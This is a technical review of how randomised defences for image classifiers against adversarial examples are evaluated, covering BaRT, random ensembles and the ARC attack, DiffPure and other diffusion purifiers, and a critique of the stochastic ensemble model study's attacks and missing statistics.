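Sitawarin and colleagues tested an improved version of BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), a 2019 defence with a strong reported record. The improved version chose from a pool of 33 transformations, including blurs, crops, colour changes and noise, and averaged the network's predictions over 20 transformed copies of each image. They tuned the transformations to make the defence as robust as they could. They then attacked 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 16/255, and scored each saved image in ten new runs.

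They varied the iterations and draws for standard EOT and for an attack with a different loss and gradient calculation. The table shows robust accuracy, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Attack | 50 iterations, 10 draws | 800 iterations, 10 draws | 200 iterations, 5 draws | 200 iterations, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EOT | 82.3% | 71.7% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| Modified attack | 80.1% | 51.7% | 66.9% | 59.6% |

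Quadrupling the draws did not improve standard EOT. An evaluator who saw its results settle in the low seventies could reasonably have concluded that the attack had converged, but the defence was far weaker than those results suggested.

Sitawarin and colleagues obtained the final figure of 6.34% by combining several changes:

- Standard EOT calculates a loss for each draw and averages the losses. The new attack averages the raw class scores first, then measures how far the best wrong class leads the correct one.
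- It halves the gradient that passes through certain blocks of the network, which gives more weight to the shortcut connections around them.
- It applies the transformations in the same order for every draw within a step. This biases the gradient but reduces its noise, and by itself it lowered robust accuracy under standard EOT from 70.79% to 51.44%.
- It uses an optimiser called AggMo, which combines several running averages of past gradients. With AggMo but without the new loss, robust accuracy fell to 23%.

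The gain from the optimiser suggests that the attack not only had noisy gradients but also used them poorly. On CIFAR-10, the new attack lowered robust accuracy only from 33.83% to 29.91%, so standard EOT can be nearly adequate on one dataset and badly misleading on another.

Averaging also cannot correct a gradient that is wrong on every draw. Some of BaRT's transformations have no usable gradient, and its designers attacked it by substituting small neural networks trained to imitate those transformations. This is a form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real defence forwards but calculates the gradient through a smooth substitute. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT and found a robust accuracy of 52.3% when the attack used imitations for most of the transformations, but 25.2% when it used exact gradients wherever they existed. Attacks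 on diffusion purification face similar difficulties with exact gradients.

### A random choice among a few models

Averaging gradients can fail even without sampling noise. If a defence picks one of two networks at random, the attacker can calculate both gradients and average them, weighted by each network's probability. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that this exact average can still lead the attack to an image that fools neither network.

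Suppose the defence chooses between linear classifiers A and B with equal probability, and the attacker has an L2 budget of 1. A's decision boundary lies 0.9 to the right of the image, and B's lies 0.9 above it. Moving the image 1 to the right fools only A, so the error probability is 50%. If the two gradients have equal length, their average points diagonally. A step of length 1 in that direction moves the image 0.71 to the right and 0.71 up, so it crosses neither boundary and the measured error probability is zero. If the two gradients pointed in opposite directions, they would cancel and the attack would not move the image.

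EOT maximises the average loss, but the success curve measures the average error. A perturbation that brings both classifiers close to a mistake can have a higher average loss than one that makes only one of them fail.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's alternative, ARC, takes the models one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. For each, it estimates the shortest route to the decision boundary and adds a step in that direction to the current change. It keeps the result only if the average accuracy of the whole collection does not rise. For linear classifiers with two classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that if every model labels the original image correctly and an adversarial change exists within the budget, ARC will find one.

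The experiments used pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. About 90% of the time, the defence chose a network trained on adversarial examples, and otherwise it chose a companion network. With one common network design, robust accuracy was 61.10% under PGD with averaged gradients but 40.71% under ARC. The adversarially trained network alone scored 45.66% under PGD, so adding the random choice had apparently made the defence worse. Ten random restarts did not help PGD, because they selected the image with the highest average loss. Robust accuracy with restarts was 62.95%. For a collection of three networks trained to have different weaknesses, robust accuracy was 43.36% under PGD and 14.88% under ARC.

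### Extra effort and larger perturbations

To break the three randomised defences they studied, Sharad and colleagues used BPDA and EOT, separately and together, and tuned them to each defence. Added randomness meant that attacks needed more iterations or larger perturbations, which they saw as a positive but limited effect.

A randomised defence can force the attacker to use a larger perturbation or to run more iterations, and these affect the success curve differently. If the attacker needs a larger perturbation even with unlimited computation, the true curve moves to the right. If the attacker only needs more iterations, the measured curve moves right when the evaluator stops the attack early, but moves back as the attack runs longer. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. Sharad and colleagues consider a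 narrower case, in which the attacker must produce an image in real time. An evaluator who claims robustness in that case should state the time limit and measure success within it.

### Checking that the attack is strong enough

The evaluator can check whether the attack has converged by doubling the iterations, then the draws per gradient, and scoring the new images on fresh draws each time. If the success rate rises by more than its sampling error, the attack has not converged. The evaluator should also retune the step size, since a large step can stop extra iterations from helping. A default setting is a poor guide, because ten iterations are often enough for a fixed classifier, whereas the attack by Sitawarin and colleagues needed more than 1,000 before its results began to level off.

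No fixed number of draws is enough for every defence. Ten were enough for SAP. In more recent tests of diffusion purification, Liu and colleagues averaged ten draws in 2024, and the 2026 MEFA paper describes averaging 20. An attacker can check whether a number is large enough by calculating two averaged gradients at the same image from separate draws and measuring the cosine similarity between them. In the earlier example, the similarity would be about 0.09 with ten draws each and 0.5 with 100. A low value means that the averages are still mostly noise. A high value rules out that problem but not a biased gradient or the failure that Dbouk and Shanbhag found.

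An evaluator needs to confirm a flat success rate with a different kind of attack, for example by changing the loss, the optimiser or the point at which the attack averages over draws. Against a small pool of networks, they can also attack each network separately and score the resulting images against the whole pool. If any of these images fools the pool more often than the EOT image does, the EOT attack has missed a better solution.

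Using a well-known package does not guarantee a strong attack. AutoAttack combined with ten-draw EOT left the Imagenette defence at 85.46% robust accuracy, close to its 89.04% without an attack. AutoAttack usually stops at the first wrong answer, which may be due to chance in a single random draw. Its special mode for randomised defences was even weaker, leaving accuracy at 88.62%.

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs that a gradient attack has failed: its success rate does not rise with the budget or levels off below 100%, one gradient step beats many, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or testing 100,000 or more random points within the budget reveals adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. With a randomised defence, some of those random points will produce a wrong answer by chance, so the evaluator has to test them again on new draws before counting any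 as missed examples.

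## Why diffusion purification has been given so many different scores

Published estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 include 81%, 71%, 51% and 42%, all at the same L∞ budget of 8/255. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and five colleagues introduced in 2022, cleans each image with a diffusion model before classifying it. Most of the spread arises because the evaluations computed the attack's gradients in different ways and counted random outcomes by different rules.

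### How DiffPure cleans an image

DiffPure first mixes the image with random noise:

xₜ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise

Here x is the image, altered or not, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps t grows. A diffusion model that generates new pictures typically uses about 1,000 steps, which leave nothing of the original. DiffPure stops after 100. With the usual noise schedule, a is then about 0.9 and the noise has a standard deviation of roughly 40 brightness levels, while the attacker can change the image by at most 8. The model then works backwards through the steps. At each one, a network estimates the remaining noise, removes part of it and adds a little new noise. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

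In tests by Yuezhang and Wei, cleaning moved attacked images further from the originals, from an average L2 distance of 1.08 to 3.64. If the noise is held fixed, however, the purifier shrinks the differences between similar images. A small random change comes out at 55% of its size with 10 noise steps and 30% with 50. Robust accuracy against an attacker who knew the noise rose from 0.1% with 10 steps to 8.6% with 50 and 23.7% with 100.

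*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) attributed the weakness of short purification to gradients that are easier to compute. The fixed-noise results suggest that longer purification also gives some real protection. However, clean accuracy falls as the noise increases.

### The cost of an exact gradient

To find the gradient, an attacker has to apply the chain rule through all 100 clean-up steps, each of which runs a large network. Software normally stores the intermediate values of every network run until the backward pass, so memory use grows with the number of steps. When Du and colleagues tried this on an energy-based defence, they ran out of GPU memory beyond 150 steps. The attack is also slow, because with 100 iterations and 20 draws per gradient, one image takes 100 × 20 × 100 = 200,000 clean-up steps, not counting the backward passes.

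Nie's team saved memory with the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the clean-up. They first reported a robust accuracy of 70.64%. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) instead calculated gradients through a surrogate clean-up with fewer, longer steps.

The exact alternative is gradient checkpointing. The attacker stores only the image and the noise at each step, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time. Memory use on the GPU stays constant, and the calculation takes about twice as long. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, used this method with 200 iterations and 20 draws per gradient, and compared the result with earlier evaluations:

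| Evaluation of DiffPure | Gradient | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Ignores the purifier on the backward pass | 81.40% |
| Nie's team | Adjoint approximation | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate with fewer steps | 51.13% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | 45.83% |

(The second row differs from 70.64% probably because the two figures belong to different classifiers, since the clean accuracies published with them also differ.)

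BPDA does badly against diffusion purifiers because it assumes that a purifier returns roughly what it receives. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tests this assumption on unaltered images. Blurring and JPEG compression leave the images nearly unchanged, so BPDA works fairly well on those defences. Diffusion purifiers change the images much more, so BPDA's gradient doesn't match what the defence does.

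Li and colleagues attacked 512 random test images three times. Raising the draws from 20 to 40 gave 45.64%, and raising the iterations from 200 to 400 gave 46.16%. Both results are within the run-to-run variation of slightly over one point, so neither increase made a measurable difference.

The choice of attack also matters. Lee and Kim found that AutoAttack succeeded less often against diffusion purification than PGD with averaged gradients. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, list DiffPure's scores for two sizes of classifier:

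| Classifier behind DiffPure | AutoAttack | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 63.06% | 46.84% |
| WRN-70-16 (larger) | 66.06% | 51.13% |

The 51.13% in the earlier comparison is therefore Lee and Kim's result for the larger network. The fall to 45.83% is a like-for-like improvement only if Li and colleagues attacked the same network. Lee and Kim's result for WRN-28-10 was already within about one percentage point of 45.83%.

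The choice of attack can even change which defence appears stronger. Nguyen and colleagues report that their purifier scores 71.09% under AutoAttack, against 63.38% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size. Under PGD, the purifier scores 59.52% and the network 66.01%. If we take each defence's lower score, the adversarially trained network does better.

### Stopping at the first error

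DiffAttack's published score for DiffPure was 46.88%, which seems to agree with these results. The attack, by Kang and colleagues, adds a term to the attacker's loss that pushes the clean-up's intermediate images off course. When Du and colleagues reran it, saved the altered images and tested them with new noise, robust accuracy was higher, at 55.49% with one noise draw per image and 61.57% with 50. Different test images may explain part of the gap, since the two evaluations also report slightly different clean accuracies.

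Du and colleagues blame a counting rule that records a success as soon as the defence gives one wrong answer during the attack. This rule especially affects DiffPure. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 89.00% with one run and 93.33% when Du and colleagues combined 50 runs, so it misclassifies some images only occasionally. A long attack gives it many chances to make such an error.

The original evaluation may also have counted chance mistakes against DiffPure. When Du and colleagues ran PGD with the adjoint gradient and re-scored the saved images with one draw, robust accuracy was 88.33%, far above the original 70.64%. (They give the number of images as 100, but the percentages fit 60.) The comparison is rough because Nie's team used a different attack, but two errors may have partly cancelled in the original score, with poor gradients making DiffPure look stronger and chance mistakes making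 it look weaker.

### How many draws the score needs

To see how much random noise affects the score, Du and colleagues attacked the same 60 images in three trials and scored the saved results with different numbers of draws:

| Draws per image | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 54.44% | 5.36 points |
| 30 | 55.00% | 58.33% | 60.00% | 57.78% | 2.55 points |
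| 50 | 55.00% | 56.67% | 58.33% | 56.67% | 1.67 points |

Each image is worth 1.67 points, so the gap between the highest and lowest trial shrank from six images to two. Three trials give only a rough standard deviation, but sampling theory predicts the decrease. The first trial scores lowest in every row and the third scores highest, as would be expected if each trial had its own run of the attack. In that case, some of the remaining spread comes from differences between attack runs, which more scoring draws cannot remove.

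The choice of images made a much larger difference. PGD with 50 scoring draws left 56.67% accuracy on these 60 images, but 41.76% on the 510 images of the main test. Even with samples this small, a gap of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

### Why voting helped against one attack and hurt against another

For the main test, Du and colleagues drew 510 images at random from CIFAR-10 and used them throughout. Every attack in the table averaged its gradients over 20 draws, apart from DiffAttack, for which they followed the original code:

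| Attack on DiffPure | Robust accuracy, one draw | Robust accuracy, 50 draws | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 80.39% | 86.08% | +5.7 points |
| DiffAttack, re-scored | 55.49% | 61.57% | +6.1 points |
| Surrogate gradients | 50.39% | 50.59% | +0.2 points |
| Exact gradients, APGD | 45.69% | 42.75% | −2.9 points |
| Exact gradients, PGD | 43.53% | 41.76% | −1.8 points |

Combining 50 draws works like a majority vote, although Du and colleagues average the raw class scores instead of counting labels, so a confident run carries more weight. If a single draw misclassifies an image with probability p = 30%, the vote almost always classifies it correctly, and if p = 70%, the vote almost always gets it wrong. Voting therefore removes the chance errors on images with p below one half and the lucky correct answers on images with p above it.

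Suppose a weak attack on ten images leaves seven with p = 0.3 and three with p = 0.8. Average accuracy on one draw is (7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.2)/10, or 55%, and a vote raises it to 70%. A stronger attack might leave four images with p = 0.25 and six with p = 0.7. Accuracy on one draw is then 48%, and a vote lowers it to 40%.

The same reversal should appear along a single success curve. Voting lowers the attack success rate at small budgets, where most images have a low error probability, and raises it at large budgets, which makes the curve steeper. Du and colleagues' results under the L2 norm fit this pattern. With a budget of 0.5, exact-gradient PGD left accuracy at 70.00% with one draw and 77.65% with 50. Voting therefore helped DiffPure even against their strongest type of attack, because that budget limited how much the attacker could change the image.

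The number of draws also changes the size of the claimed improvement. Du and colleagues report that their attack, MEFA, lowers robust accuracy by 18.82 points more than DiffAttack, to 42.75% rather than 61.57%. With one draw each, the difference is 9.8 points. The 42.75% is for a version of DiffPure that averages 50 draws, but DiffPure normally answers after one. MEFA's one-draw figure of 45.69% should therefore be compared with Li and colleagues' 45.83%, and the two agree closely. MEFA's attack success, measured on the images DiffPure classifies correctly before the attack, is about 49% with one draw and about 54% with 50.

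### The energy-based defence

The largest fall in the MEFA paper concerns another purifier, which Mitch Hill, one of the paper's authors, had earlier designed with two colleagues. It uses an energy function U, a network that gives low values to realistic images, and repeats

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (η²/2) · ∇U(xₖ) + η · noise

for 1,500 steps, where η is the step size. Each step moves the image towards lower energy and adds fresh noise. Under BPDA with 20 draws per gradient, the original robust accuracy was 54.90%. MEFA brought it down to 6.08%.

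These two figures belong to slightly different defences. The derivative of one clean-up step is the identity minus (η²/2) times the second derivative of U. The original network uses a piecewise-linear activation function, so that second derivative is zero almost everywhere. The exact gradient of the clean-up is then the same as BPDA's, which treats every step as the identity, so it gives the attacker no advantage over BPDA.

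Du and colleagues therefore trained a new version with a smooth activation function. It scored 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under exact gradients, a drop of about 44 points on the same network. The original network scored 53.5% when they repeated the older attack. Its true robustness could be as poor as the smooth version's, since a gradient that carries no information about the purifier is not evidence of protection. One way to find out would be to build adversarial images on the smooth version and test them on the original.

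### Disagreement about the noise

Even with better gradients, evaluators must still decide how to treat randomness. Li and colleagues average the gradient over noise that the attacker cannot predict. Du and colleagues define the defence as a fixed classifier that outputs the average of infinitely many runs, which they approximate with 50. Yuezhang and Wei use the same noise for the attack and the test, which gives their figure of 23.7%. They attribute the rest of DiffPure's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

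Yuezhang and Wei argue that EOT is a transfer attack. It optimises an image against an average over many runs, but the test uses a single new run. They found that changing the noise causes about 170 times as much variance in the cleaned image as changing the input within the attacker's budget. The average correlation between an EOT perturbation and one built for the noise in the test was only 0.17.

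An attacker who does not know the noise in advance cannot avoid that mismatch, so the low correlation does not prove that EOT solved the attacker's actual problem poorly. The objection also applies less to Du and colleagues' averaged classifier, because the attack and the final score both average over runs.

Yuezhang and Wei's figures probably overstate the contribution of randomness. Their EOT attack left DiffPure with 59.3% accuracy, 36 points above the fixed-noise result. Li and colleagues' stronger attack would cut that gap to about 22 points. Yuezhang and Wei expect averaging over many more draws to reduce it further. Li and colleagues saw no gain from increasing the number of draws from 20 to 40, but that is a small increase when the noise is so dominant, and a different kind of attack might still do better.

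Li and colleagues also tried DDIM, a clean-up method that adds no new noise, although the starting noise was still random. Clean accuracy rose from 90.49% to 93.50%, while robust accuracy fell from 45.83% to 41.21%. The noise added during clean-up therefore improves robustness, at least against this attack, but lowers accuracy on clean images.

Liu and colleagues count the noise as real protection, but find that DiffPure has little ability to remove adversarial perturbations. They propose training the diffusion model on these perturbations so that it removes them as well as adding randomness. Li and colleagues propose a similar remedy for different reasons. Their retrained model, ADBM, was on average 4.4 points more robust than DiffPure on CIFAR-10. This advantage is small compared with the errors in earlier evaluations, so it is reliable only if both models faced an equally strong attack.

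DiffBreak, an attack by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, produced the lowest score by changing how the perturbation is limited. According to *TARO* (2026), it makes smooth, large-scale changes to the image and limits them with a measure of visual similarity instead of an L∞ or L2 norm. Such changes are hard for diffusion models to remove because they resemble ordinary variation in photographs. A version of DiffPure built on a newer diffusion model had a robust accuracy of 0.0% against this attack. That is strong evidence of a weakness, but the result cannot be plotted against L∞ distance, and it does not contradict a score of 46% at 8/255.

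### A current claim at a single budget

Researchers still use old scores as baselines. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues present a classifier built from coupled oscillators with random starting states. Against AutoAttack's version for randomised defences, with 20 draws per gradient, its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 76.63%, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points over five trained models. They claim an improvement of 5.34 points over DiffPure's 71.29%, arguing that both figures come from the same protocol. But DiffPure's score fell to about 46% under stronger attacks, and the new classifier's score might fall at least as much.

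Habibi and colleagues' own tests give a reason for caution about their white-box result. Adversarial images made for a separate ResNet-50 network lowered accuracy to 70.59%, six percentage points below the accuracy under the white-box attack. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence should do at least as well as one who has never seen it. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score further.

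They increased PGD's iterations from 10 to 100 at one perturbation size, and accuracy fell from 79.80% to 76.10%. They did not raise the L∞ budget to see whether success approaches 100%, which could have exposed a failing attack. This test should be practical here because the classifier has no long clean-up to differentiate through. A version with the randomness switched off scored 76.81%, so an evaluator could also run the full set of attacks for fixed classifiers on it without averaging over draws.

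### Why full curves are rare

Computing time is the obstacle to plotting such a curve for DiffPure. Each of Du and colleagues' experiments took nine days for 510 images at one budget. On the same hardware, testing a single attack on a single defence would take three months for a curve with ten budgets and six months for one with 20. Re-scoring saved images cannot give results at new budgets, because the attacker needs a new altered image for each one.

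Surrogate gradients take about 4 minutes per image, compared with 18 for MEFA, but they make a weaker attack. An evaluator could use them to estimate the rough shape of the curve and run the exact attack at a few points. Alternatively, the evaluator could attack fewer images at more perturbation budgets. Attacking 128 images at each of four budgets would take about as long as attacking 510 at one. The standard error at each budget would be at most 4.4 percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether success keeps rising towards 100%.

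A simpler version of the defence would save more time. When Li and colleagues cut DDIM's clean-up from 100 steps to one, robust accuracy rose only from 41.21% to 41.41%, and clean accuracy fell by less than two points. If clean-up accounts for nearly all the computation, a nine-day experiment would take a few hours, and a 20-point curve about two days. The curve would be complete and use exact gradients, but it would describe the one-step defence rather than DiffPure.

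## The stochastic ensemble study that used these curves

In 2021, Qin and colleagues plotted full success curves for a defence that answers each query with a different random group of neural networks. They also presented the work as a poster at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They concluded that, at small distortions, even the most capable attacker could not easily do better against this defence than against the best existing randomised defence in their comparison. The evidence for this is weak, because the attacker who knew the most did not use that knowledge well.

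### How the defence answers a query

The idea comes from network security, where a "moving target defence" keeps changing a system's configuration so that whatever an attacker learns soon goes out of date. Qin and colleagues call their version the stochastic ensemble model (SEM). An ensemble is a group of networks whose outputs are added together. For each query, the SEM

1. picks how many networks to use, from one to three;
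2. picks an architecture, or network design, for each;
3. picks the noise level that each network was trained with;
4. adds noise to the image, runs the chosen networks and combines their class scores into one answer.

The collection has 17 networks from nine design families, including several depths of DenseNet, ResNet and VGG. Qin and colleagues trained each network on images with added noise at standard deviations of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.5, giving 51 combinations. Forty of these scored above 77% accuracy, but eight scored about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. For such networks, the SEM uses versions trained without noise.

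The description of the selection step mentions only seven architectures. If each network in an ensemble has a different architecture and one of three noise levels, there are still 1,155 possible ensembles (21 single networks, 189 pairs and 945 trios), before counting different depths.

Randomised smoothing also uses noise training. A smoothed ensemble adds random noise to the image, as the SEM does, but always uses the same networks. The SEM also varies the networks, so that the gradients keep changing during an iterative attack.

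### The attackers and the baselines

Qin and colleagues defined five attackers, from the best informed to the least:

| Attacker | Networks known | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| A | All | Sees which ensemble is active at each step and follows its gradient, but cannot predict the next one |
| B | All | Learns the active ensemble only from time to time, so attacks the same one at every step |
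| C | Half | Imitates the SEM's random selection using the known networks |
| D | Half | Attacks all the known networks together as one fixed ensemble |
| E | None | Sees only the class probabilities |

Attackers A to D used BIM, MIM and PGD, with 20 iterations for BIM and MIM. Attacker E estimated gradients with NES and SPSA, using up to 5,000 queries.

The study tested four other defences for comparison: a single network, an ordinary ensemble, a single smoothed network and a smoothed ensemble. Testing each against white-box and black-box attacks gave eight baselines, labelled F to M.

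*Adversarial robustness in deep neural networks based on variable attributes* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an expanded journal version, gives more detail about the baselines. The ensembles used a DenseNet, a ResNet and a wide ResNet, and the smoothed versions had a noise level of 0.25. Two other published ensemble defences, RSE and ADP, did no better than the smoothed ensemble, so the smoothed ensemble became the main baseline.

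### How an altered image counts as a success

All the tests used CIFAR-10. For each image, the evaluators searched for the smallest successful perturbation with up to 10 search steps and 20 bisection steps. They ran the SEM N times at each candidate perturbation and recorded the labels. On unaltered images, the most frequent label was correct 93.4% of the time.

Twenty bisection steps are far more than the method can use, because most of them refine a number that would come out differently on another run. Three steps narrow a range of 8/255 to 1/255, a single brightness level, and all 20 would narrow it by a factor of about a million.

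Let fⱼ be the share of the N predictions that give label j, and y the correct label. In the 2021 paper, an untargeted attack succeeds if

the most frequent label is not y, or maxⱼ fⱼ ≥ α

with α = 0.3. As printed, the second condition looks at the largest share of any label, including the correct one. An image that the SEM gets right 95% of the time would count as broken, because 0.95 is more than 0.3. The curve would start near 100% before the attacker had changed anything.

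The workable reading is that a wrong label has to reach α:

the most frequent label is not y, or maxⱼ≠ᵧ fⱼ ≥ α

This is an interpretation of the 2021 formula, but a safe one, since Qin and colleagues print it this way in the journal version. The two formulas treat some typical votes very differently:

| Share for the correct label | Largest share for a wrong label | As printed in 2021 | If a wrong label must reach 30% |
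|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | success | failure |
| 75% | 25% | success | failure |
| 65% | 35% | success | success |
| 28% | 20% | failure | failure |

For a targeted attack, the attacker's chosen label must either win the vote or reach 30%. That formula needs no correction.

The meaning of α is also somewhat unclear. Qin and colleagues call it an "abstention threshold" and cite Hung and Fithian's rank test, in which α is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. They also mention a two-sided binomial test. But the formula compares α directly with a share of the votes and contains no test.

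The 30% rule is stricter on random defences than on fixed ones, for which the threshold makes no difference. It may also be stricter on the SEM than on the smoothed ensemble, if some altered images reliably fool a third of the SEM's possible ensembles and none of the rest. This makes the comparison with the baselines more demanding, which is a strength of the study.

The rule is still lenient on the defence if attackers can retry. An image that fools 29% of ensembles counts as a failed attack, but an attacker who tries it three times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

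### Results

The results come as plotted curves with no table of success rates, so the findings are mostly about which curve lies above which.

Under untargeted white-box attack, the ordinary ensemble was the weakest baseline, worse even than a single network. Smoothing helped, and the smoothed ensemble was the strongest baseline. The main result in the SEM's favour is that no attacker could easily achieve a higher success rate against it than the rate recorded for the smoothed ensemble.

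Against targeted attacks, the SEM did better than the baselines at small distortions, but at larger ones attackers A and C sometimes succeeded more often against it than against the smoothed ensemble or a single smoothed network. Qin and colleagues suggest that the wrong class nearest to an image differs between networks trained on the same photographs, while the changes needed to reach any particular class differ less. Random switching would then disrupt an untargeted attack more than a targeted one.

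The SEM showed no gain over the smoothed ensemble under black-box attacks, whether targeted or untargeted. Qin and colleagues attribute this to how often the SEM picks networks with little or no noise training. The comparison is hard to interpret because the journal version gives the smoothed baseline's noise level as 0.25 in its set-up but apparently as 1 when it discusses these attacks.

Two variations made the defence worse against attacker A. In one, the SEM used six, seven or eight networks per query instead of one, two or three. In the other, every network was a wide ResNet, and only the noise level (seven values from 0.12 to 1.25) and the training method varied. This single-architecture version was more vulnerable under both kinds of attack, and in the targeted tests it did worse than an ordinary ensemble with no randomness. Qin and colleagues compare random selection among similar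 networks to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and suggest that the random switching helps the attacker find changes that work generally.

### Was attacker A really the strongest?

Qin and colleagues' conclusion depends on attacker A being a good stand-in for the most capable attacker. This attacker knows every network in the collection, but at each step follows the gradient of only one random ensemble. If the SEM picks one, two or three networks equally often, the attacker gets about 40 network gradients over 20 iterations. These come from different ensembles, with different noise, and point in different directions.

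Attacker D knows only half the networks but uses every one it knows at each step. With about 20 usable networks, it computes roughly 400 network gradients over the same number of iterations. In the untargeted tests, D did about as well as A, and better with PGD. This resembles one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, and suggests that A's attack was poor. A could have used D's method on the whole collection, and would probably have done better than either attack did.

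Qin and colleagues conclude instead from D's success that defenders should keep the collection of networks secret. Secrecy may well help, but the result is at least as informative about how the attackers used what they knew.

The variation with larger ensembles suggests the same conclusion. Qin and colleagues argue that bigger ensembles resemble one another more, so an image made for one is more likely to fool the next. But with six to eight networks per query, A also gets about 3.5 times as many gradients at each step, which makes the average less noisy. Part of the apparent drop in robustness could therefore come from a better attack rather than a weaker defence. If so, averaging more gradients would also raise A's success against the standard SEM.

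Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages gradients over many draws of the defence at each step, which none of the attackers in the 2021 paper does. The journal version relabels A and B as EOT attackers but omits the number of draws per step. It keeps the 20 iterations and reports nearly the same results, so the attacks were probably the same. The smoothed ensemble's gradient was easier to attack because its networks were fixed and only the noise changed. The two defences may therefore have faced attacks of unequal quality, even though the settings matched.

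Averaging over the SEM's random selection would have been easy. Because the defence adds up class scores, its average score for a class is

Σₖ (chance of selecting network k) × (average score from network k)

An attacker who knows the collection can run every network once and weight the results, so only the added noise needs sampling, not the 1,155 ensembles. Qin and colleagues use the same fact to argue that the SEM is equivalent on average to SWEEN, a fixed, weighted ensemble of smoothed networks. They treat this equivalence as a reason to expect robustness, but it also gives the attacker a fixed target.

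Attacker B had the worst results in nearly all the tests, which led Qin and colleagues to recommend changing the ensemble less often, but B's results don't support that recommendation. B built each image for one ensemble, but the evaluators scored it on N random ones, so B was making a transfer attack. If the defence kept the same ensemble for an hour, an attacker who learned which one it was could target the networks in use. Changing the ensemble less often also does nothing to stop an attacker who owns copies of the networks and can run any combination in private.

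This criticism applies less to the black-box test, because NES and SPSA already average over many queries when they estimate a gradient. An attacker could still repeat each query to cancel out more of the randomness. *Random Logit Scaling* tests randomised defences this way, using a different black-box attack. In the paper's main results, the attack averages up to ten queries at each step. Its success rate reached almost 80% against one earlier defence and 70% against two others. Neither version of the SEM study describes a similar test.

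### Missing numbers

Neither the 2021 paper nor the journal version gives N, the number of draws, which matters a great deal under the 30% rule. If a particular wrong label has a 25% chance of coming up on each draw, the attack should count as a failure. But the observed share would still reach 30% about 47% of the time with ten draws, 15% of the time with 100, and almost never with 1,000.

The number of test images is also missing, and the discussion of the curves includes no confidence intervals. At a success rate of 50%, the choice of images alone gives a 95% interval of about ±10 percentage points with 100 images and ±3 with 1,000. Several findings are that two curves are "similar" or that one "cannot easily exceed" another, and readers cannot tell how many of these comparisons would hold for a new sample of images.

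### Later work on switching between networks

Nobody seems to have published an independent attack on the SEM itself. Some of the same researchers later tested related defences against better-informed attackers and got very different results.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Stochastic Ensemble with Adversarial Robust Lottery Ticket Subnetworks*, built a random ensemble from 40 sparse networks that keep between 7% and 70% of their connections. They used four architectures and trained all the networks on adversarial examples. Their attacker knew all 40 networks and averaged gradients over them, which fixes the main fault in the SEM evaluation. At an L∞ budget of 8 brightness steps, the ensemble's robust accuracy was 67.72%, compared with 52.3% for the better of two ordinary adversarially trained networks.

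Clean accuracy was 87.01%, so the attack success rate was about 22%, compared with about 40% for the individual sparse networks. This is better evidence that random selection can help, but Peng and colleagues did not try the ARC attack, which Dbouk and Shanbhag designed for random ensembles on which averaged gradients fail.

A less favourable result comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic ensemble selection based on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Estimation for Adversarial Robustness*. This defence has ten sub-models and answers with whichever is least uncertain about the image. The choice isn't random, but the aim is again to keep the attacker from knowing which gradient to follow. The table shows accuracy under PGD at 8/255:

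| Defence | Attacker uses substitute networks | Attacker averages all the real sub-models |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-based selection | 74.42% | 0.75% |
| The same, starting from an adversarially trained network | 82.66% | 37.36% |
| Smoothed ensemble | 82.76% | 19.56% |
| Adversarially trained ensemble | 73.24% | 48.09% |

Without adversarial training, the defence lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew the sub-models and averaged their outputs. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that switching models determines how hard the gradient is to find, not how robust each sub-model is. The SEM may lose less robustness, since its networks differ more in design and most were trained with noise. But the smoothed ensemble also lost most of its accuracy in this test, so noise training alone gives little protection.

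Even the 37.36% accuracy may be too high. When the budget doubled to 16/255, it rose to 43.32% under the same attack, so PGD must have missed successful perturbations at the larger budget.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a random ensemble to be useful when the defence picks one classifier at a time. It also gives a method for finding the best selection probabilities and a way to train classifiers for such an ensemble. The SEM's designers chose varied networks, assuming that different architectures would have different weaknesses.

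### What a rerun would need

A new evaluation would need the original networks, or a similar collection, and the probability of selecting each one. The most important change would be to let attacker A use the whole collection at every step. With 40 networks, one noise sample for each and 100 iterations, an attack computes 4,000 gradients per image at each budget, compared with about 40 for the original A. This is feasible for images as small as CIFAR-10's. The evaluator would then check that the attack had converged.

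ARC would be a useful check on the averaged attack, but it would need adapting because it processes networks one at a time and the SEM usually combines several. Attacks on the smoothed ensemble should be tuned with the same care.

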